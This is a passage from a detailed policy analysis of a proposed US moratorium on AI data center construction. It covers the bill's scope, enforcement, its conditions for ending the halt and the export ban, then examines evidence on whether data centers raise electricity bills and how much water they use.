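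The 100-megawatt site would be a harder case. Newer chips usually do more calculations for the same electricity, so the owner could increase the site's compute by replacing chips, without building anything or drawing more power. The owner could point out that Ocasio-Cortez's office described a halt to expansion, and that neither the building nor its power supply had expanded. But the bill's definition of a data center includes its equipment, and most people would call replacing equipment with something better an upgrade. If chip replacements were legal, the country's AI computing power could keep growing inside existing buildings for as long as chips kept improving.

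The two halls are the simplest case. Together they are rated at 22 megawatts and use liquid cooling, so they meet the power test. If two unrelated companies owned and operated them, each hall would count as 11 megawatts, and only the use test could apply.

### Compensation for stopped projects

Congress can probably impose a moratorium like this under the Commerce Clause, which gives it power over trade between the states. According to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, lower courts have widely held that this power covers the internet, and data centers are an essential part of the internet, but no court has ruled on data centers themselves.

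The bill contains nothing about compensating the owners of stopped projects. They could still sue, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a restriction on using property can sometimes count as a taking. A temporary restriction is not automatically a taking, according to the law firm Vorys, which has written about data center moratoriums. In 2002, for instance, the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. Courts consider how long the restriction lasts, how much it costs the owner, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations for the investment, and what kind of government action it is.

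A company with a half-built campus would have a better claim than most because it would have spent heavily on a project that was legal when it started, and the bill has no end date. Vorys considers these claims stronger when a moratorium amounts to a ban in practice, as this one might. A company that had only bought land would have a weaker claim because it could sell the land or build something else.

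Developers have already sued over local moratoriums, but some of their arguments would not work against Congress. According to WilmerHale, ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center in North Carolina after Chatham County issued a zoning permit confirming that the land could be used for one. The company argues that state law protects its right to continue. But state law can't override an act of Congress, so a developer stopped by the Moratorium Act would need a federal argument, such as the one about takings.

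A lawsuit like that could last for years. In the meantime, owners and builders would have to pay the costs that Troutman lists: idle workers, stored equipment, and longer insurance and bonding. Their contracts would determine how those costs are divided. The bill makes no exception for work to make an unfinished building safe.

### Who would enforce the halt

S&P Global (2026) calls the bill sweeping and its plan vague, and sees signs of "theatrics". The section on enforcement gives some support to that view. The bill has no fines or criminal penalties, and it does not expressly authorize any agency to order a company to stop building. It also doesn't specify who must obey, so if work continued illegally, the lawbreaker might be the owner, the construction firm or a tenant installing its own servers.

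To check compliance, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, require written answers and inspect sites. The secretary could also make "future permitting" conditional on obeying the halt, but the Energy Department issues very few of the permits a data center needs. Local governments issue most building permits, and states issue many of the environmental ones. The secretary "may" use these powers but does not have to, so an administration that wanted more data centers could leave the powers unused.

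The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a project. Courts have sometimes granted the government such orders under laws that did not mention court orders, but this too would depend on an administration willing to sue. Banks and insurers might do more to enforce the halt than the government, since few would finance or insure a billion-dollar building that federal law forbids anyone to finish. The largest technology companies would feel less of that pressure because they can pay for much of their construction themselves.

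## What would have to happen for the halt to end

The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws covering every item listed in section 3(b) of the Moratorium Act, and one of those laws expressly ended the halt. On the day of the November press conference, NewsRadio 560 WHYN reported more loosely that the halt would last until Congress set federal regulations for AI. A law requiring companies to label AI-generated images would be such a regulation, but it would not satisfy any item on the list.

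The list has eight items. Three concern AI in general, and five concern data centers that companies build or upgrade after the halt ends. Because the bill leaves its main terms undefined, most of the items could be manageable or close to impossible, depending on how strictly one reads them:

| Later laws must ensure | Who could check | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review and approval of AI products before release | An agency that Congress would have to choose | Makers of the most powerful models need a license | No AI product reaches Americans without approval |
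| Policies to prevent job displacement due to AI | The Labor Department, with difficulty | Limits on AI layoffs, plus retraining | Nobody loses a job to AI |
| A share of AI companies' wealth for the American people | The Treasury | A new tax on AI companies | Every American receives a share |
| No increase in consumers' utility or electricity bills | State utility commissions | Data centers pay for the plants and lines they need | No customer's bill rises at all |
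| No worsening of climate change or harm to the environment | Federal and state environmental agencies | Pollution limits and clean power | No emissions or damage of any kind |
| Power for affected communities to approve or reject a project | Courts | The local council votes | Everyone the project affects has a say |
| No government subsidy | Tax and economic development agencies | No special tax breaks | No public help of any kind |
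| Union jobs with strong labor standards | The Labor Department | Union construction crews | Union jobs for permanent staff too |

Congress would need to pass all eight kinds of law, either at once or separately over several years, because the bill joins them with "and". A blog post defending the bill, scienceandpower's *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, wrongly claims that any one of the eight would do, which would make the bill far milder. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, slightly overstates the requirement by describing the later legislation as "not limited to" the listed items, a phrase that does not appear in the bill.

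### What it would take to "ensure" each condition

No law on data centers could guarantee that electric bills never rise. Courts usually avoid readings that make a law impossible to satisfy, so they would probably accept a serious set of rules with some means of enforcing them. The timing also favors a looser reading, because the halt would end when Congress enacted the laws, before anyone had built a data center under them. Congress would therefore have to judge the laws by their likely effects. If a data center opened five years later and raised its neighbors' electric bills, the halt would not come back.

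The condition on AI products resembles the government's approval of new drugs, which must also be "safe and effective". It would be easy to check whether Congress had set up such a review. The bill requires a review aimed at safety, not proof that every approved product is safe. Deciding what counts as an AI product would be harder, since the term could include a chatbot, a spam filter or a phone with an AI camera. Even under a strict law, a foreign company could post a model online for anyone to download before US officials had seen it.

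Preventing job displacement would be a huge undertaking if the predictions quoted in the bill's findings are right. One, from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The condition requires only "policies" to prevent this, but it would be hard to tell whether they worked, since a company that cuts staff may be using AI, losing sales or both. In Asterisk, Nat Purser argues that lawmakers should expand unemployment insurance instead of giving false assurances that displacement won't happen. That might be the better policy, but it helps people after they lose their jobs, so it may not meet the condition.

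The condition on sharing the wealth would be simpler to meet. Sanders has already proposed a "robot tax" on corporations that use AI, according to The Spectator Australia's *Inside the Democrats' AI skepticism* (2026). The bill sets no minimum, so even a small tax might technically be enough.

State utility commissions approve the rates that most households pay, so they could check whether a data center had covered the cost of its own power plants and lines. Showing that it had no effect on anyone's bill is much harder, because fuel prices and storm repairs also push bills up. Politicians and analysts also disagree about whether data centers have raised bills so far. In a statement from his office, Frank Pallone blamed them for increases that customers already face and ruled out any further rise, even of "a single cent". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it is far from clear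 that data centers caused higher rates, and points to a study that linked them to lower ones. A commission that shared Cato's view could approve a project that one sharing Pallone's would reject.

If the environmental condition were read strictly, no large building could meet it. Even a data center that runs entirely on solar power takes up land, and manufacturing its chips and concrete produces emissions. In practice, Congress would have to set limits and treat meeting them as sufficient.

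It would be easy to check whether a community had the power to reject a data center, but harder to decide which communities count as "affected". The AI Now Institute points out that connecting a data center in one town can raise bills for all the utility's customers in the region. On that view, a household 100 miles away might deserve a vote. The bill also leaves open what happens if one affected town approves a data center and another rejects it.

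Tax records and contracts would settle most questions about subsidies. A sales tax exemption for servers is clearly a subsidy, while a tax deduction open to every business probably isn't. States and localities offer many of the tax breaks, so Congress would have to stop them or bar subsidized projects. The union condition could be met for construction, because developers can sign agreements with unions before work begins. But American workers decide whether to form a union, so no developer can guarantee that the permanent staff will have one.

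### Why the halt has no end date

A halt with no end date stays in force until Congress acts, and disagreement on one condition would be enough to prolong it. If both chambers accepted seven of the eight conditions but could not agree on the community veto, companies still could not build. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of passing in a given Congress, all eight would pass only about 17% of the time. The real odds would be somewhat better, because lawmakers who support one condition tend to support the others.

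However, the conditions would not bind Congress. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that one Congress cannot bind a later one, which can repeal or change its laws. An 1871 law preserved old criminal penalties unless a new law "expressly" provided otherwise. Congress reduced crack cocaine penalties in 2010 without such a provision, but the Court still applied the lighter penalties to people who had committed their crimes earlier and had not yet been sentenced.

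Congress could therefore drop the community veto, lift the halt for hospitals only, or repeal the whole Act without meeting any of the eight conditions. Legally, the conditions are only the sponsors' view of what Congress should do first. But repeal would need a majority in both chambers, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators could usually keep the halt in place even if most of Congress wanted to end it. A president could also keep it in place by vetoing the repeal, if just over a third of either chamber voted against an override.

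The requirement that Congress end the halt expressly would matter most if Congress passed an AI law that didn't mention the halt. *Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes two appeals courts that disagreed in December 2020 about a similar requirement. A 2009 law required any later law that kept government records secret to cite a particular provision, and Congress then restricted the release of gun-tracing data without citing it. The Ninth Circuit held that the restriction did not qualify, while the Second Circuit held that it did. Courts strongly presume that a new law does not repeal an old one by implication, according to the same journal, so a general law on AI safety would probably leave the halt in force. A law setting up permits for new AI data centers might end the halt without saying so, because companies could hardly use the permits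 while construction was illegal.

### Other ways to end a pause

The AI Now Institute and Pallone both support a national moratorium, but their versions would end differently:

| | Moratorium Act | AI Now Institute | Pallone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the halt | Eight conditions and an express provision | A date | A way to protect air, water and power bills |
| Who would write the rules | Congress | Local governments, states and utility commissions | Not specified |
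| If nobody agrees on rules | The halt continues | Building resumes | The halt continues |

The AI Now Institute has not said how long its proposed national pause should last. Its guide, *Moratoriums*, includes a six-month pause in Prince George's County, Maryland, a one-year pause in Groton, Connecticut, and a three-year pause that Indigenous groups have called for on tribal lands. New York's pause on state environmental permits for sites of at least 50 megawatts lasts up to a year, according to Brookings. A national pause of similar length would give state and local officials time to write rules but would not force them to. AI Now also wants any federal rules to leave states free to adopt stricter ones, a protection the Moratorium Act lacks. AI Now lists the Act as a strong example of a time-bound moratorium, although the Act has no time limit.

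Pallone's test is narrower, but it would still be hard to meet if he meant "a single cent" literally. He did not give the detail a bill would need.

Hawley's version is narrower still. A spokesperson said Hawley wanted a halt until Congress guaranteed taxpayers no rate increases, according to a Washington Examiner article reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. In Georgia, Democratic Senator Raphael Warnock has proposed a statewide moratorium that would lift one project at a time. Newsweek says a project could go ahead if it did not raise water or electricity bills, did not pollute, and involved no nondisclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. Someone would still have to judge each project, but a developer could win approval by changing its plans, without waiting for lawmakers to agree on a national AI policy.

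### Leverage or an indefinite ban

The sponsors mostly defend the halt as a way to gain time. They believe a temporary ban would give the government time to create strong safeguards, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a Guardian article republished by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. But if Congress only needed time, a deadline of a year or two would be enough. The lack of a deadline makes more sense as a bargaining tool.

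*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), from the socialist magazine Jacobin, defends a moratorium on those grounds, calling it "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, so they have little reason to accept new rules. During a halt, inaction by Congress would cost them money every month, and companies with billions of dollars in unfinished buildings would want a deal. If the halt had an end date, however, they could wait it out.

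It is less clear that the companies would want the deal the sponsors have in mind. Repeal would suit them better than eight new laws, and they could lobby for that instead. The halt would also hurt some companies less than others. A company with many data centers already running could keep selling AI services while its rivals were unable to expand, so it might be in no hurry to see the halt end. People who oppose all data centers would have little reason to compromise, because a deadlock would give them what they want.

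Exowatt's *A Data Center Moratorium Is a Moratorium on America's Future* calls the likely result "an indefinite ban with no realistic off-ramp", because Congress has passed no meaningful AI legislation despite years of discussion. Exowatt sells energy systems to data centers, so it has an interest in continued construction, but its concern about Congress is reasonable. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Clash* (2026) cites a similar warning from the news site Axios that projects could be stalled for years. Purser calls the bill a "policy grab bag" and says that combining so many problems in it makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

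Congress's record is an imperfect guide because it has never had to write AI rules while a major industry was at a standstill. That pressure would probably produce a law, most likely a narrower compromise that included protection against higher electricity bills, a protection that Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Pallone and Hawley all want. The compromise would fall well short of the eight conditions, but Congress could still use it to end the halt.

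### Quarterly reports on every AI data center

The Moratorium Act would also require the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress every three months and put the reports online. For each AI data center, they would have to include:

- Energy use, infrastructure needs and water use.
- Greenhouse gas emissions, air quality at the site's boundary, wastewater, heat, cooling chemicals and noise.
- Wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs.
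- Financing, and any agreements about land or with utilities and governments.
- A certification that the site has received no federal, state or local subsidies.

Many existing sites have received tax breaks and could not truthfully provide the certification. The bill does not ban subsidies for existing sites or penalize those that fail to certify, so this may be a drafting mistake.

The secretary could collect and verify the information using the same subpoenas, written questions and inspections as for the halt itself. The bill does not directly order companies to submit data, so getting it would depend largely on how willing the secretary was to use those powers.

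The reports would help officials judge the environmental and labor conditions. They would be less useful for electricity bills, because they would show how much power a site used but not how that affected other customers. They would not cover whether AI models were safe. The reporting requirement would outlast the halt unless Congress repealed it too. scienceandpower suggests that a compromise bill could keep the reports and drop the halt. Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have already proposed something similar in their GRID Act, which would require data centers to publish their current and future utility use and to have their own power source.

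### The ban on exporting AI hardware

Section 4 of the Moratorium Act would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI use, to any country without laws "comparable" to the eight conditions. The ban would start the day the act became law. It would also cover reexports, in which a buyer ships the hardware on to another country, and some transfers within a country.

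The sponsors' summary describes a ban on US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware. The bill's wording is broader, covering any product that contains an integrated circuit, including ordinary servers, network switches and storage. The ban depends on how the product would be used, so an office could still buy American laptops, but a company could not buy an American network switch for an AI data center. The bill defines "AI data center" only for section 3, so the Commerce Department or a court would have to decide whether that definition also applies to exports.

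The bill does not define "comparable" either. Under a strict reading, a country would need government approval of AI products, protection against job displacement, union jobs, a community veto and a ban on subsidies, among other things. The United States would not have these laws when the ban began. China already makes companies register many public chatbots with its internet regulator, which is closer to the bill's first condition than anything in American law, but it subsidizes data centers and does not allow independent unions. The European Union regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but it does not require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model.

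If no country had comparable laws, the ban would apply to every country. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* mentioned China as one of the countries affected, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The change would be greater for allies such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Canada. American companies building data centers in those countries could not send their own servers there. The bill has no exception for allies and no grace period for other countries to pass the necessary laws.

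The ban partly answers the objection that a halt in the United States would push data centers abroad, though it would not necessarily slow AI development elsewhere. Purser argues that the United States should save its influence over chip supplies for international agreements on AI safety, and that many of the conditions have nothing to do with safety. The Commerce Secretary could meet some of that objection by reading "comparable" more loosely, for instance by deciding that strong safety rules were enough regardless of a country's labor laws. But the bill refers to the whole list, so a court might overturn that decision.

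If Congress passed all eight kinds of law, the halt would end at home, but the export ban would still apply to any country that had not done the same, unless Congress also repealed section 4.

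## The argument from electricity bills

Electricity prices came up in nearly every call for a moratorium, from the first campaign letter to Pingree's remarks in November. As an argument for a halt, the complaint needs four premises:

1. Data centers are adding a large amount of new demand for electricity.
2. The new demand raises what households pay.
3. Other rules cannot prevent this soon enough.
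4. A halt would lower bills, or at least hold them down.

The evidence is strong for the first claim but depends heavily on the region for the second. The last two claims are only partly true.

### How much demand data centers are adding

The most detailed national estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research lab. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the US total. In their central forecast, this use more than triples by 2030, to 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of the US total.

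Smith and colleagues took the number of chips and servers that manufacturers had shipped or expected to ship, multiplied it by the average power each machine draws, and added cooling and other overheads. This avoids relying on developers' announcements, which often include projects that nobody builds. But forecasts of chip sales change quickly, and the researchers assume that the grid can power every machine. They give a range of 9.5% to 15.3% for 2030. When Pallone told a House subcommittee in June that the lab expected data centers to use possibly "over 15 percent", he was quoting the top of that range, which requires every uncertain number to come out high.

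EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, also expects steep growth. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* gives a range of 9% to 17% for 2030, about 60% above the institute's previous scenarios.

The first premise is therefore sound, but by the lab's figures data centers would account for only about a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. A moratorium would not affect the rest, which would come from other sources, including new factories and electric cars.

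### How a large new customer changes other people's bills

A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Much of a power system's cost is fixed, because poles, wires and power plants cost about the same to own however much electricity people use. A large new customer spreads that cost over more kilowatt-hours, which lowers the average price. But it also uses spare capacity, and once that runs out, the utility has to run its most expensive plants more often and build or buy new ones, which raises the average price.

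Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a total cost of $1 billion, or 10 cents each, and a new data center buys another 2 billion. If serving the data center costs $150 million more, the utility spends $1.15 billion on 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the average cost falls to about 9.6 cents. If it costs $400 million more, the average rises to about 11.7 cents. At $200 million, the average stays at 10 cents, because each added kilowatt-hour costs the same as the existing ones.

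Households don't necessarily pay the average, however. Cost allocation, meaning the rules that decide which customers pay for new power plants and lines, can change the result completely:

| Extra cost | What the data center pays | Price for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | The average price | 9.6 cents |
| $150 million | A discounted $100 million | 10.5 cents |
| $400 million | The average price | 11.7 cents |
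| $400 million | The full $400 million | 10 cents |

Whether a data center is cheap or expensive to serve, households pay more if it gets a discount and nothing extra if it pays the full cost.

Customers can also miss out on a saving because of how regulators set rates. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) complains that some utilities combine up-to-date costs with old, lower sales figures. In the example, such a utility would divide $1.15 billion by 10 billion kilowatt-hours instead of 12 billion, and customers would pay 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour when 9.6 cents would cover the cost.

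Outsiders often cannot check who is paying. In October 2025, 20 House Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez, wrote to the data center industry's trade group about rising bills. Their letter (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025) cited a review of nearly 50 regulatory cases in which contracts between utilities and data centers were frequently confidential. It also cited an estimate that utilities in seven eastern states passed more than $4.3 billion on to customers in 2024 for transmission upgrades to connect data centers. Customers normally pay for transmission lines over decades, so most of that money has not yet appeared on bills.

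### The cost in PJM

The clearest evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes northern Virginia, the country's best-known cluster of data centers, and New Jersey, the home state of Pallone and Hamawy.

Utilities in PJM pay separately for the electricity their customers use and for capacity, which is a power plant owner's promise that the plant will be available in a future year, including when demand peaks. PJM sets the capacity price in an auction based on a forecast of that peak. Old and new plants in the same area generally get the same price, so when the forecast rises and few new plants are offered, customers pay more for the old plants too.

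According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the capacity price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It has been between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since then, and would have gone higher without price caps.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuses, estimated how much of this was due to data centers by calculating what each auction would have cost without them. According to its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the latest auction, for the year starting in June 2028. Over four auctions they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%. Most of that was for data centers that had not been built yet. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that unbuilt data centers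 accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers in the auction for the year starting in June 2027.

Politicians have sometimes used the monitor's numbers imprecisely. The 2025 letter says data centers raised PJM's "generation costs" by 82%, but that was the increase in capacity payments for one year, and capacity made up only 17% of wholesale costs in the first half of 2026. Pallone said in June that ratepayers had paid over $9 billion "last year" for the electricity data centers need (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup*, 2026). His figure is probably the monitor's for the first of the four auctions, and it also covers only capacity. PJM (2026) warns that auction totals differ from what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have contracts that protect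 them from the auction price.

Data centers' effect on capacity payments accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026. A home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month, or 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, if its utility passed on the whole amount. The figure leaves out any effect on energy or transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) noted.

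The monitor's estimate could be too high because it removes the data centers but leaves the supply of power plants unchanged. At lower prices, some owners might have closed plants or kept them out of the auction. Even by the monitor's numbers, the latest auction would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centers. That is around $200 per megawatt per day, roughly seven times the price for 2024, so data centers can't be the only reason capacity became expensive. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's shortage to both data centers and problems in the global supply chain.

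High capacity prices have spread beyond PJM. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that customers of the state's two main utilities are paying 29% to 50% more for their electricity supply than two years ago, largely because of capacity auctions. One of the two utilities, Ameren, is in MISO, a grid that neighbors PJM.

### What the national studies found

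Across the country as a whole, the effect is much smaller, and researchers disagree even about its direction.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study led by EPRI, concluded that data centers had lowered electricity prices. Developers may choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so simply comparing states could make data centers look good for bills. The study therefore used the length of interstate highway that federal planners drew in each state in 1947 as an instrumental variable. States with more planned highway tend to have more data centers today, but the 1947 plan should have no other effect on current electricity prices, once population and economic output are taken into account. The method works only if that assumption is true, and highways might have affected prices in other ways, for example by attracting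 factories. The statistical link between the planned highways and data centers was also fairly weak, although the result held up under a test designed for that problem.

Researchers at MIT examined utility data and found a small increase instead, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). A third team, from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, also found a small increase, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas took a different approach and modeled which power plants would run each hour in 23 regional markets.

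| Study | Period | Price measured | Effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | Household | 0.4% lower for each 10% increase in data center capacity |
| MIT, in EconoTimes | 2010–2024 | Household | 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, in Slashdot | 2020–2025 | Household | 4% of the total increase |
| Kay and colleagues | By 2025 | Wholesale | 6.9% higher nationally, 15% in northern Virginia |

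Three of these results are closer together when expressed as effects on household bills. Household prices have risen by about a third since 2019, so 4% of the increase is a little over 1% of the price. The Dallas figure of 6.9% is for wholesale power. The same researchers estimate that energy makes up about half of a typical retail price, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *One monthly bill Americans can’t avoid is quietly surging*, so that increase would add around 3.5% to a bill. At current prices, the three estimates come to between $2 and $6 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours.

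Watten's team and the MIT researchers reached conflicting results, although they studied overlapping years and both measured household prices. Watten's team estimates a 6% reduction for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. The conflict may be partly because one study compared states and the other used data from individual utilities. The type of utility also seems to matter, since the MIT researchers estimated a 5.6% increase at investor-owned utilities and no increase at customer-owned cooperatives.

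Neither study contradicts the evidence from PJM, because both stop in 2024 and PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues also warn that limits on new supply could reverse their result. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, finds the same regional split in Lawrence Berkeley's research, which did not link growing demand to larger price rises nationally but found an exception in PJM.

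None of this supports the claim in Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), the letter that more than 230 groups sent to Congress. The letter said electricity rates rose 21.3% from 2021 to 2024, "driven largely by" data centers. The MIT estimate is a tenth of that increase and covers 14 years.

Some people can face a serious problem even if the average effect on bills is small. A November study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

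### What else is raising bills

Households paid an average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in July 2026, up 4.9% from a year earlier, according to federal data cited by EconoTimes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), as summarized by Utility Dive (2026), shows that household prices rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. After inflation, the average price across all types of customer was only 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010. Nearly all of the 3% increase came in 2025, when prices rose 2.6% after inflation.

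Electricity prices rose most in places with obvious causes other than data centers. California's prices rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation, and a major reason was spending on power lines, much of it to prevent wildfires. Falling electricity sales added to the increases there and in New York and New England, because utilities had to spread the same fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours.

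Maine's prices rose by more than 4 cents. For 2025, the lab pointed to repairs after the 2024 storms, payments to households in the state's community solar program, and expensive natural gas. Pingree was right in November that Maine's electricity is expensive, but the lab did not list data centers among the causes.

Even in PJM, energy costs have recently risen more than capacity costs. The monitor's figures for the first half of each year show where the increase came from:

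| Part of the wholesale cost, per megawatt-hour | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Total, including smaller items | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Energy cost $155 in January 2026, $82 in February, and $40 to $48 from March to June, so a winter price spike explains much of the increase. Data centers probably made the spike somewhat worse by adding to demand. But total demand in PJM was only 2.5% higher than a year earlier, which alone seems unlikely to have raised energy costs by 48%.

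Electricity rates will rise further whatever happens to data centers. Utilities asked regulators for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, and regulators had approved 64% of the money requested since 2021. Low gas prices, low interest rates and flat demand helped keep electricity cheap in the 2010s, but Rhodium Group, a research firm, says gas exports and wars have made cheap gas less dependable.

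### Could other rules work in time?

Pallone's case for a halt depends on urgency. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, technology companies promised the White House that they would cover their own power costs. Pallone called the pledge "toothless" and said federal regulators' new rules could take years.

The delay is a real problem, and making data centers pay for their own power lines would solve only part of it. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 announced data center projects in Texas, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects added 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs, or about $15 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase, and transmission charges for the other 32%. When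 the model allowed developers to build gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. At least in Texas, then, new supply matters more than who pays for the power lines, and power plants take years to build.

Some rules do work quickly, though. PJM's price cap reduced the cost of the auction for the year starting in June 2026 by about $3.2 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). But a cap does not create new power plants, and the latest auction left the region about 6,800 megawatts below its reliability target, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, which would stop them from raising the price for everyone else. PJM's own plan would let data centers secure their own supply and require those that don't to reduce their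 demand when power is short (Allsup, 2026, *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin*).

A national halt would not be quick either, since Congress would have to pass it. If Congress had enough votes for a halt, it would probably also have enough for a law that made data centers pay for the power they need. But a halt would apply from the day it became law, while utility commissions would need time to put new payment rules into effect.

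### What a halt could do for bills

A halt could not undo the capacity prices that PJM's auctions have already fixed until May 2029, and the next auction is due in December 2026 (Hong, *PJM 2028/29 Auction Clears at Cap as Supply Shortfall Persists*), before the new Congress meets. If that auction covers the following year, as the sequence suggests, a halt could not lower the main capacity price until June 2030. Existing data centers would also keep using power.

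The effect on later auctions could be large because the price depends on demand forecasts. PJM could remove a canceled data center from its next forecast, without waiting for the date the center would have opened. The forecast behind the latest auction included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand, of which 16,436 was growth beyond existing sites. Removing half of that growth would have more than covered the 6,800-megawatt shortage.

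Nationally, the benefit would probably be modest. Kay and colleagues expect data centers' effect on wholesale prices to grow from 6.9% in 2025 to 12.3% in 2028. If a halt prevented all of that growth, wholesale prices would be about 5% lower, saving a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month around $4 a month. The real saving by 2028 would be smaller, because companies will finish some projects before any halt could become law. The estimate also leaves out capacity payments, and these forecasts are not very stable. Kay and colleagues earlier forecast an increase of 20% to 50% by 2028.

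A halt could raise bills in some places. Suppose the utility in the earlier example, with 10 billion kilowatt-hours of sales, has already built lines and a power plant for the new data center at a cost of $100 million a year. If the halt stops the data center from opening and no contract makes the developer pay, existing customers have to cover $1.1 billion, or 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, when they might have paid 9.6 cents with the data center. A utility that has not started building would avoid this problem, but if it had plenty of spare capacity, its customers would still lose the saving from sharing fixed costs with the data center.

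A halt might also give power companies time to catch up with demand, but only if they kept building. New Jersey's investigators say investors are already reluctant to pay for new plants because nobody knows how much data center demand will grow. With an open-ended halt, investors would also have to guess when Congress might lift it. If they waited to invest, the shortage could return soon after data center construction resumed.

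Households in places like New Jersey have the most to gain, because demand from planned data centers is already part of the capacity price there. Pingree's constituents in Maine would gain much less, since they would still pay for storm repairs and expensive gas.

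## The argument from water, air and noise

At the November press conference, McGovern accused data centers of poisoning water, and Pingree blamed them for dirty air and harm to people's health. Other supporters of a moratorium say data centers also drain local water supplies, warm the climate and disturb their neighbors with constant noise. There is good evidence that a large site can strain a town's water system and that on-site gas turbines can emit a lot of pollution, but much weaker evidence that data centers poison water. Data centers' greenhouse gas emissions are still a small part of the national total, but they are growing fast, and local rules can do little about them.

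### How much water a site uses

Data centers use most of their water for cooling. In a common design, pipes carry warm water to a cooling tower on the roof or next to the building, where it falls through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which carries heat away. That water counts as consumed because nobody else in the area can use it. A site's withdrawal is all the water it takes in, including what it later returns to a sewer or river.

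*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiles water withdrawal figures for 65 data centers around the world from company reports and a research paper. The typical site consumed 74% of the water it withdrew, compared with about 12% for US public water supplies. The last column below converts the figures into the number of average American homes that would use the same amount of water indoors, at 138 gallons a day per home (Masanet, 2026, *Estimating data center water use*).

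| Site | Average withdrawal, gallons a day | Homes using as much indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center | 270 | 2 |
| Large office building | 18,000 | 130 |
| Large hospital | 74,000 | 540 |
| Median data center | 121,000 | 880 |
| Average data center | 436,000 | 3,200 |
| Largest data center | 3.9 million | 28,000 |

American farmers typically apply about 1.5 feet of water a year to irrigated land. At that rate, the median data center uses enough water to irrigate about 90 acres, and the largest uses enough for nearly 2,900. Many farms therefore use more water than a typical data center, but they seldom take it from a town's drinking water pipes.

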